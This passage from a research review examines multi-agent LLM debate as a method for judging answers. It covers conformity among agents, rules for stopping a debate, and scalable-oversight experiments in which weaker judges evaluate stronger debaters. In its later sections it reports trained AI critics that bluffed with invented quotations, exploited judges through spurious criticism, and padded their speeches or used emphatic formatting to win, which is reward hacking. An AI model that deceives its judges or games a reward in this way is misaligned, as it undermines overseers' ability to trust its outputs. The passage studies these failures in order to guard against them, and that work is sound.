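Overall accuracy barely changed. After three rounds, the majority was right 1.2 percentage points more often than the opening vote for Qwen and Gemma and 0.5 points more often for Llama, a difference that could be chance. Llama's overall gain was small because its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions, where harmful changes to the group's answer must have outnumbered corrections.

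To find out when agents settled on an answer, the researchers interrupted them after they had read the other responses but before they had written any reasoning. Among agents that later changed their answers, 65% of Qwen's, 52% of Llama's and 49% of Gemma's already gave their new answer when interrupted. In the control condition, the shares were 22%, 35% and 13%. Many agents therefore wrote their arguments after choosing the answer those arguments appeared to support.

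When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either the other agents' reasoning or only their final answers, the reasoning had about twice as much influence. This suggests that the agents weren't simply copying the majority's answer. But wrong reasoning can also persuade an agent, so their agreement isn't necessarily trustworthy.

The researchers estimate how much a unanimous group's agreement is worth from the correlation ρ between its members' errors:

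effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three voters if their errors are independent, but as only one if they are always right or wrong together. On contested questions, the debating groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone. A unanimous verdict after a long debate is therefore only slightly better evidence than one agent's verdict.

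In most of the later rounds, the agents repeated themselves without making progress. Between turns 6 and 11, the debating groups' results changed by half a percentage point while the agents generated about eight million tokens. Llama's responses grew by an average of 573 characters between turns 1 and 11, and the share that mentioned another agent rose from 39% to 60%. Ji's panel started repeating itself much earlier, with second-round arguments that differed little from those in the first round.

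### Why another study found so little change

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, reports a seemingly opposite result. Across six settings, 92.2% to 96.6% of members ended a debate with the option they had chosen before it began. The study used 50 survey questions on political and social issues, with no correct answers. Two-member debates lasted four turns, with the members alternating, and three-member debates lasted five. The members were several GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines.

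Both results can be true because one describes the groups that start out split and the other describes all the individual members. Suppose 100 groups of three answer one question each. In 85 groups everyone agrees from the start, and the other 15 are split two to one. If the dissenter in each split group joins the majority, all 15 groups end unanimous, but only 15 of the 300 members have changed their answer, so 95% have kept it.

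The studies also differ in ways that could affect how readily agents change their answers. Most of the questions Batra and colleagues used have reference answers, so an agent can discover a mistake. Their agents read each other's latest final answers in every round. Qian's members saw each other's initial answers, but after that they saw only the text of the replies, not the option each member currently favored. Qian's debates were also shorter. Nobody has varied these features separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

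Comparing only the first and last answers would miss a member that switched and then switched back, so Qian also counted changes from turn to turn in the two-member debates and found them in 4.1% to 5.2% of comparisons. Most of these changes followed an explicit concession. When one member objected and the other reported strong agreement with the objection, the second member changed its option 55% to 100% of the time, though each configuration had only 16 to 20 such turns. When the second member kept disagreeing, it changed its option at most 3.1% of the time.

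In a further test, Qian secretly instructed one member to oppose what the other had just written. The share of replies that expressed mild disagreement in return rose from 26% to 76%, but the share of members that switched options rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Members can disagree much more often while their answers stay almost the same, so a stopping rule should track the verdicts rather than the tone.

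### Longer debates on legal questions

In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), accuracy gradually fell with more rounds of discussion and rose modestly with more agents. The agents decided whether articles of Japanese law supported a statement, a yes-or-no task with known answers. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, with two to five agents and one to five rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall to agents confirming one another's mistakes. This fits the conformity in the twelve-round debates, but average accuracy could also fall for other reasons. Repeated switching could produce the same curve if more groups happened to be on the wrong answer in later rounds. Drift could too, although the researchers tried to limit it by showing each agent only the two most recent turns. Neither Batra and colleagues nor Qian measured drift, so we don't know how often it happens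 in debates like theirs.

Together, these studies support a cap on debate rounds because later rounds add cost and can make wrong verdicts unanimous. Both reasons hold whether or not any verdict switches repeatedly, which is the usual argument for a cap.

### Who speaks when

In the averaging model described earlier, two judges can swap verdicts forever only if they revise at the same time. The agents in the study by Batra and colleagues all revised at once, the arrangement most likely to produce oscillation, and they still settled. This is stronger evidence against sustained oscillation than if they had settled while taking turns.

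In Qian's two-member debates, the speakers took turns. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show what speaking order does. A direct test would run the same judges on the same pairs with both arrangements, then repeat the turn-taking debates with the judges in reverse order.

The order in which an agent reads messages can matter separately from the order in which judges speak. Batra and colleagues moved an agent's own previous response from after the other agents' responses to before them, which shifted the agent's preference by at most 0.03 on the logit scale. If the agent initially finds two answers equally likely (zero on this scale), that shift changes its chance of choosing either one by less than one percentage point.

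Relabeling a response as the agent's own, without changing its text, had a much larger effect. It shifted the preference by 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. For two equally likely answers, that raises the chance of choosing the relabeled one from 50% to between 68% and 79%. A program that attributes messages to the wrong judge could therefore change the verdicts, so its developer should check the labels before the order of the messages.

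When judges take turns, a developer can run the debate a second time with the speaking order reversed. If the two final verdicts differ, the result depends on the speaking order. This check follows the same logic as swapping the order of the two answers, and it likewise doubles the number of model calls.

### Ways to end a debate

A stopping rule can depend on the number of rounds, the current verdicts or how much the panel is still changing. Every rule below except the first also needs a cap on the number of rounds, because its condition may never be met.

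| Rule | The program stops when | What the developer needs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cap | It has run the chosen number of rounds | A number of rounds |
| Unanimity | Every judge gives the same verdict | Nothing |
| Stable scores | A score changes by less than a set amount | A threshold |
| Wald's sequential test | The evidence for or against useful agreement is strong enough | Scored debates with known outcomes |
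| Comparison of successive rounds | The spread of correct verdicts across a dataset barely changes twice in a row | A dataset with correct answers |

The unanimity rule takes little compute and works on a single pair. But it can't distinguish judges who have found the right answer from judges who have conformed. After the three-round debates, 9.8% of Qwen's groups and 19.2% of Llama's were unanimous and wrong, compared with 6.6% and 11.8% when the agents worked alone.

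D3's stable-score rule has the same weakness, since the scores can settle in favor of the wrong answer.

### Comparing one round with the next

Hu and colleagues combine three of these rules. Seven copies of a model first judge a pair independently. In each later round, they read the previous evaluations and judge again in parallel. If all seven then agree, the program returns their verdict. If they never do, it returns the majority verdict after ten rounds. As printed, the algorithm doesn't check the first verdicts for unanimity, so it runs at least one round of debate even when all seven judges agree from the start.

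The more unusual part of the method decides when to stop debating across a whole dataset. After each round, the program does the following:

1. It counts how many of the seven judges were right on each pair.
2. It fits a smooth distribution to those counts, using a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions. The two parts can represent pairs on which most judges succeed and pairs on which most fail.
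3. It turns the result into a cumulative curve, which gives the share of pairs at or below each level of judge accuracy.
4. It measures the largest vertical gap between this curve and the previous round's, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
5. It stops if the gap has been below 0.05 in two consecutive rounds.

Suppose the estimated accuracy was 50% or lower on 40% of the pairs in one round and on 44% in the next. The gap between the two rounds' curves at 50% accuracy is then 0.04. If the gap is no larger anywhere else, the later round passes, and the debate ends after one more round that passes.

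Nobody can run this rule on a single unlabeled pair, because the first step requires the correct answers and one pair doesn't provide a distribution. A developer could instead run it on a labeled set, note the round at which it stops, and use that number as a fixed cap for similar unlabeled pairs, though the cap may not suit every new pair.

The statistic can also be zero when verdicts oscillate. Suppose all seven judges are right on one set of 50 pairs and wrong on another 50. If every verdict reverses in the next round, all seven are wrong on the first set and right on the second, so the curve doesn't move and the statistic is zero. A low value therefore shows that the panel's overall accuracy is stable, but individual verdicts may still be changing.

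On JudgeBench, the judges converged quickly. By the second round, they were usually either all correct or all wrong, as we would expect if they were conforming. On a set of image questions, though, the statistic for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell below the threshold by round 3, rose above it again, and settled only from round 6. These changes were in the spread across the whole dataset, so they don't show that any single verdict switched back and forth.

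### Debate against a seven-judge vote

The table compares debates of up to ten rounds with a majority vote over seven independent verdicts, on the two datasets of paired text answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Hu and colleagues report the margins as standard errors.

| Judge | JudgeBench, vote | JudgeBench, debate | LLMBar, vote | LLMBar, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.6% ± 3.9 | 56.7% ± 3.9 | 57.8% ± 2.8 | 58.8% ± 2.8 |
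| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5% ± 3.9 | 59.7% ± 3.9 | 66.2% ± 2.7 | 69.8% ± 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8% ± 3.8 | 58.9% ± 3.9 | 60.3% ± 2.8 | 62.6% ± 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1% ± 3.7 | 68.1% ± 3.7 | 77.8% ± 2.4 | 81.8% ± 2.2 |

The margins appear to be 95% margins, which are about twice as wide as standard errors. With 620 JudgeBench pairs and an accuracy of 68.1%, the standard error is 1.9 points and the 95% margin is 3.7. On LLMBar, the margins match a sample of about 1,200, although Hu and colleagues say they used all 419 pairs. If the larger sample counts the same pairs more than once, these margins are too narrow.

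Debate did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but some of the gains are tiny. For Gemini on JudgeBench, the gain is 12 more correct verdicts out of 620. Both methods judged the same pairs, so a paired test of the verdicts that changed would be more informative than comparing the margins.

Debate's advantage over voting shrinks to an average of only 0.3 points across all six datasets. Debate won 15 of 22 comparisons, tied one and lost six, but some of the losses were large. With Llama on sports questions, accuracy fell from 81.8% with a vote to 74.0% with debate. Debate could also use up to eleven times as many calls as the vote, since each judge could speak in ten further rounds.

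Hu and colleagues also used Gemini to test an adversarial design, in which debaters argued for and against a position before a judge decided. The design scored 60.7% on JudgeBench and 73.9% on LLMBar, about 3 points below a single judge on each. They suggest this is because the wrong side gets an equal chance to persuade the judge.

The stopping rule ended the debates after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy was at most 1.0 point lower than with all ten rounds and never higher. Hu and colleagues also compared the rule with a fixed three-round debate, using Gemini.

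| Dataset | Rounds used by the stopping rule | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-Bench | 4 | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| JudgeBench | 6 | 67.7% | 67.6% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 5 | 73.8% | 73.4% |
| MLLM-Judge | 5 | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| JudgeAnything | 8 | 85.7% | 85.1% |

The paper describes the adaptive rule as using fewer rounds on average than the fixed debate, but it used more on every dataset. On JudgeBench, going from three rounds to six seems to have corrected one more verdict out of 620. These results support a simple cap of three rounds more than they support the adaptive rule.

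A lower threshold made the debates longer. On JudgeBench, Gemini ran all ten rounds with a threshold of 0.01, but stopped after six with 0.05 and after four with 0.20.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a standard method for deciding when to stop collecting data. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies it to debate. After each round, a separate model reads the agents' positions and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. The program then checks whether that score is more typical of debates that have converged usefully or of those that haven't.

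If f₁ and f₀ give the probability densities of a score s in those two kinds of debate, the evidence after r rounds is

Λ = log[f₁(s₁) / f₀(s₁)] + … + log[f₁(s_r) / f₀(s_r)]

The program stops and accepts the agreement if Λ reaches log((1 − β) / α). It stops and reports no consensus if Λ falls to log(β / (1 − α)). α is the accepted risk of declaring useful agreement when there is none, and β is the accepted risk of reporting no consensus when there is useful agreement. If both are 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94.

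In one of the simulated settings, scores average 0.67 in debates that have converged and 0.37 in the others. A first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the running total, so the debate ends after one round. A first score of 0.65 adds 1.50, and a second score of 0.65 brings the total to 2.99, just enough to end the debate. A first score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, and the program reports no consensus.

This arithmetic assumes that each round supplies new evidence. If the agents repeat themselves and the score is 0.60 every time, each round still adds 0.90, and the total crosses the upper limit after four rounds even though the agents have said nothing new since the first. In Morandi's simulations, a correlation of 0.6 between successive scores raised the two error rates from about 1.5% to about 7%.

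Morandi also tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three agents from 2025 and 2026. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | GSM8K, calls | GSM8K, accuracy | MMLU, calls | MMLU, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on the opening answers | 3.0 | 99.0% | 3.0 | 94.4% |
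| Five fixed rounds | 15.0 | 99.0% | 15.0 | 93.8% |
| Wald's test, cap of eight | 4.1 | 97.0% | 32.0 | 94.2% |

On GSM8K, the test almost always stopped the debate after one round. On MMLU, debates reached the cap on 99.5% of questions because the agents agreed as strongly on wrong answers as on right ones, with agreement scores averaging 0.95 in debates that ended wrong and 0.93 in those that ended right. Morandi treats this as a useful warning that the score doesn't indicate correctness, but a developer who ignored it would pay for 32 calls instead of three.

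The opening vote was at least as accurate as both longer methods and used the fewest calls. None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant, and both benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Still, Wald's test saves calls on GSM8K only when compared with an unnecessary five-round debate.

The calibration is another weak point. Morandi used 40 questions per task to estimate the two score distributions, one for debates that ended with right answers and one for those that ended with wrong answers. If GSM8K debates are right about 99% of the time, 40 of them should produce fewer than one wrong answer on average, so the wrong-answer distribution for that task is probably based on very few examples.

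Morandi simulated JudgeBench instead of running real debates on it, and chose the simulated distributions to reach a target number of rounds. The simulations are therefore no evidence of how well Wald's test would work on pairwise judging.

A simulation comparing Wald's test with a stable-score rule has a similar problem. The rule stopped when two successive scores differed by no more than 0.05, and it was right 50.1% of the time, against 98.3% for Wald's test. But the simulation drew each score independently of the last, so a small difference between two scores was a coincidence. In a real debate, scores may stabilize because the agents have settled on their answers, so the rule could do better.

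### What to return at the cap

A cap on rounds ends the debate, but the program still needs a way to choose the result. The simplest is a majority vote, which always produces a winner if the number of judges is odd and each must pick one of the two answers.

Nguyen and colleagues first require unanimity, then accept a supermajority of more than 66% if the agents still disagree at the turn limit. With three agents and two possible answers, at least two agents (66.7%) always agree, so this fallback is an ordinary majority vote. In a separate voting method, the agents discuss the question for a set number of rounds and then vote. If the vote is tied, they hold one more round and vote again.

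Requiring unanimity worked better than voting after discussion for the larger models and worse for the smaller ones. Qwen3-32B averaged 88.6% with unanimity and 85.2% with voting, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.5% with unanimity and 68.5% with voting. But a majority vote on three independent samples beat both debate methods for these two models, at 90.0% and 73.1%. It did worse than both for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the best rule depends on the model.

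Another option is to use a separate adjudicator. If it sees only the question and the two answers, it adds a vote that the debate hasn't influenced. It can use the debate's arguments if it reads them too, but they may mislead it just as they can mislead the judges. The adjudicator is less likely to share the judges' biases if it is a different or stronger model.

When a panel hasn't settled on a winner, calling a tie is more accurate than naming one. Whether a tie is a problem depends on how people use the result. A leaderboard can record ties or drop them, but a program that has to select one draft can't do either.

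Returning the first verdict loses little accuracy on average, judging by the small differences between opening votes and debates in the studies by Morandi and by Batra and colleagues. The opening verdicts are also the only ones the judges reach independently. But the program then runs a debate and discards any correction it produces.

Human review makes sense when errors have serious consequences and few pairs need it. Morandi recommends sending debates to a person or a stronger model when the test finds no consensus in the panel, and keeping them separate from debates that reach the cap with the test still undecided. In the JudgeBench simulation, the rule classified 38% of pairs as lacking consensus, which would be a lot for people to review. That figure mostly reflects the assumption that 38% of the debates wouldn't converge.

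None of these studies compared the fallback rules on debates whose verdicts were still changing at the round limit. Average results may be a poor guide to these debates, which are rare and probably harder than usual.

### One pair with a three-round cap

In the earlier example about red wine on wool, answer B covers more fabrics but wrongly recommends hot water. Three judges give independent opening verdicts on the two answers, then debate for at most three rounds, all revising at once. The program stops early if they agree. After every round, it also checks whether the majority verdict has changed.

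| Stage | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority | Changes so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening verdicts | A | A | B | A | 0 |
| Round 1 | B | A | B | B | 1 |
| Round 2 | A | A | B | A | 2 |
| Round 3 | B | A | B | B | 3 |

In round 1, Judge 1 switches from A to B after accepting Judge 3's argument that B is more thorough. The program continues, because a single change may be a correction. In round 2, Judge 1 returns to A in response to Judge 2's warning about hot water. The majority is now back to a verdict it had dropped, so the program flags the pair. In round 3, the last round allowed, Judge 3 repeats the point about thoroughness and Judge 1 moves to B again. This third change confirms that the verdict is switching repeatedly.

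The result now depends on the fallback rule. Using the latest majority gives B, using the first verdict gives A, and pooling all the verdicts from the four stages gives a tie at six each. A person who knows how to wash wool would choose A.

Some of the other stopping rules would miss the problem. The judges split two to one at every stage, so a program that tracked only the size of the majority would detect no change after round 1. If its rule was to stop when the level of agreement became stable, it would stop there and return B, the worse answer. To detect the switching, the program has to record which answer is winning.

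Counting changes in the majority requires no correct labels or calibration, so it works on a single new pair. It adds no calls to the debate, which takes 12 here, or 24 if the program repeats it with the answers swapped. The program could save three calls by stopping at the first flag in round 2, although a panel that has switched back once may still settle. Whichever verdict the program returns, it should include the flag, because a user who sees only "B" can't tell that a two-round cap would have returned A.

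## Two debaters before a weaker judge

Two debaters with assigned answers can't adopt each other's answers as panel members do, so the main question is whether their arguments help the judge. In most experiments, the judge knows less than the debaters or is a weaker model, because researchers want to find out whether people could use debate to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The judge usually gives a single verdict after a set number of rounds.

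Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. In the standard version, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. A better test is whether the judge is more accurate with debate than alone.

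### Stories the judge could not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters for three rounds. It wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a model that hadn't read the story chose the most persuasive one. The table shows how often the judges picked the correct answer.

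| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Without help, the language model judge did about as well as guessing, which would give 50%. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, and debate closed about 60% of the gap between the two.

The debaters could quote the story. A program compared each quotation with the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. In one story, a man poses as an alien to get a job. A debater arguing that the narrator doesn't see the man as a hero quoted the narrator's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Verification showed the judge that the line was in the story, even though the judge couldn't read the scene.

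The judge's accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, since the wrong side could then invent events more easily. It was highest when the judge saw only quotations. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the judge parts of the story, and the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

A genuine quotation can still mislead if the debater leaves out a passage that contradicts it. In a debate, the opponent can supply that passage. A consultant has no opponent, and in 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judges had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. Debate still depends on the debater arguing for the correct answer to find the right passage. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, that debater had chosen its quotations poorly.

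Khan and colleagues also ran debates of up to six rounds with language models as judges. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate. The researchers still used three rounds in their main tests so that debaters could criticize each other in the second and defend themselves in the third.

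Human judges may want more rounds of debate than language models can use. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, none usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. The human trials didn't vary the number of rounds, so we don't know whether extra rounds would have made the judges more accurate.

Having the judge evaluate the same transcript more than once worked better than extending the debate. Taking the majority verdict from three GPT-4-Turbo judgments raised accuracy by 4 points.

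### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when no text is hidden from the judge. Three of their nine tasks hid an article from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds before four judges.

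Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the comparison with a judge working alone was less favorable. The table covers the text tasks.

| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against no help, nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

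Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so it could learn little from them. Even GPT-3.5's gain on the tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw was only just significant (p = 0.037). Khan and colleagues found something similar when they used GPT-4 in every role, with debate doing worse than simpler prompting on nine of ten public datasets.

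Debate helps most when the judge can't see the text, because the judge starts out close to guessing and each genuine quotation gives it information it can't get any other way. When nothing is hidden, the judge can often work out the answer itself, and a debate adds a persuasive case for the wrong answer as well as the right one. Even on the tasks with articles, every judge did best when it could read the article.

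A judge comparing two chatbot answers normally sees the question and both answers in full, so the results without hidden text are the better guide. The results with hidden text may apply when the answers depend on a document too long for the judge to read.

A good argument doesn't help if the judge can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical mistake of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case.

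Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did having the debaters speak in turn instead of at the same time.

The researchers also tested debates in which the first model argues for the answer it believes. On text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, and when it argued alone, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges rejected wrong choices much more often but also accepted fewer right ones. An opponent therefore helps most when the first model is often wrong. On the tasks with hidden articles, where the model was right 88% of the time, judges were more accurate without an opponent.

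### A single critique of code and logic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models and let each debater argue for its own view. A proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic, a copy of the same model, decides whether the solution is correct and argues for that view. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. This is a fairer baseline because the proposer doesn't have to defend an answer it considers wrong.

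The researchers also described the work in a forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which gives worked examples and a list of concerns.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (P), the share of the judge's uses of the label that are right, with recall (R), the share of the solutions deserving the label that receive it:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, correct and incorrect. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41, because its F1 for incorrect solutions is zero.

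The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, and the logic tasks were the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The last column shows debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 points.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
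| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because the original prompt had made the judge too skeptical in consultancy. The researchers didn't rerun the logic pairs with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

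Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. One problem was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's code rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the code. When a critic took part, it pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then checked a tree with three nodes and a requested total of 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the code.

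GPT-OSS-20B, acting as judge, failed to make this kind of check. The proposer's code gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge replied that the code handled zero as a special case, which it did not, and accepted the solution.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the three successful pairs, the judge did its own checking in at least 88% of its correct verdicts, with or without a critic. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it seems to have summarized the critic's speech instead of checking it.

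Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The paper reports that the judge's raw ability did not predict the result, though the forum post's opening summary gives the simpler explanation that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. For that explanation to hold on code, the threshold of ability would have to fall between a judge that solved 59% of the problems and one that solved 65%.

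In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's, so someone who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly. A judge is needed when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics weren't told to mislead anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judges would resist a dishonest one.

Rebuttals made almost no difference for the three successful pairs. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening speech, it reached the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable. The matching verdicts are stronger evidence than the lack of a significant difference in scores, because rebuttals that change at most 6% of verdicts can't change accuracy by more than 6 points.

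### Debaters trained to win

Models might learn to use later rounds better if they were trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. Each role earned a reward when a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sided with it. They did not train the judge.

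With a critic, the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw the solution alone. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so adding the critic made up a little under half of the 4.7-point difference between judging the solution alone and training on the correct answers.

In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, letting the solver rebut the critique did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With a rebuttal, this weaker judge became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the ordinary judge and one critique.

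The critic's behavior suggests why. Against the weakened judge, it routinely bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. A rebuttal gives the solver a chance to expose the bluff. The solver's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading a rebuttal.

### Long speeches and persuasive ones

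Debaters may win by writing more or by sounding convincing, whichever answer they defend. There is strong evidence that length helps. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo favored the longer speeches. In the 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues at first set no length limit on critiques, and the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem.

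All three studies that used long arguments before a judge therefore limited speech length. In the hidden-story experiments, debaters had up to 150 words per speech and consultants had up to 300, so the judge received at most 900 words over three rounds in either case. The researchers asked debaters for 100 words and discarded drafts under 70 or over 150. In the training runs, critics lost reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

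A word limit can also stop a critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake, and it doesn't prevent other tricks. With a 150-word limit, the trained critic turned to bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the debates.

The evidence on persuasiveness is more favorable to debate. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports that judges also became more accurate as debate prompts evolved to win more often, but calls this relatively weak evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found only a small effect.

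These results could be too optimistic for two reasons. Models sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, which makes the judge's task easy. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also puts much less pressure on the judge than training does. Kenton and colleagues report that a separate 2026 study by Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way and found that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, even though the solutions improved.

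Verifying quotations stops one kind of deception and could work outside reading tasks. A program could check whether a passage a critic quotes from an answer appears there, which would have caught the trained critic's invented quotations. For code, the program could run the example that the critic says fails.

### How many rounds to allow

If the judge can see both answers, one speech per side is a sensible default. No debate is needed if the judge does as well alone on a sample of labeled pairs. Each debater should see both answers before it speaks, so that it can criticize its opponent's answer in its only speech. A rebuttal is worth testing when the judge is weak, since rebuttals helped in that case in training. Otherwise, the money may be better spent on asking the judge for several verdicts on the same transcript.

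The cap on rounds also needs a word limit. One round of 450-word speeches gives the judge as much to read as three rounds of 150-word speeches, and without a limit a debater could win even a single-round debate by writing more.

Oscillation can't be used to support this cap, because the main comparisons recorded the judge's verdict only at the end of each debate and so don't show whether it changed between rounds. A developer could check for oscillation by asking the judge for a verdict after each round, in separate calls that leave out its earlier verdicts. For a three-round debate, this takes only two extra calls per pair.

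## Evidence from leaderboards and training runs

The experiments described so far mostly used pairs of answers built to isolate one effect. Leaderboards and training runs use judges on ordinary answers and at a larger scale, and developers then choose or train models to score well. The results are closer to everyday use but harder to interpret, because length, formatting and quality vary together.

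### Asking for detail on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues adapted to match answers by length, ranks models by how well they do against GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. For each of the 805 instructions, it compares its own answer with the other model's and gives the probability that the other model's is better. The average of these probabilities is that model's win rate.

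The developers did not correct for length at first because people in the data they analyzed had shown similar preferences. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, then measured how much the win rate depends on length. They ran six models with a standard prompt, with a request to be concise, and with the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible." The columns marked "corrected" show the win rates after the length correction.

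| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
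| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64% of the time when it wrote in detail and 23% of the time when it was concise. With the standard prompt, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 scored about the same, but asking Claude for detail put it almost 9 points ahead. Detailed answers may deserve part of this advantage, since in a similar comparison by Hu and colleagues, people preferred them almost as strongly as GPT-4 did.

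### Setting the length difference to zero

The correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction:

P(judge prefers m to b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

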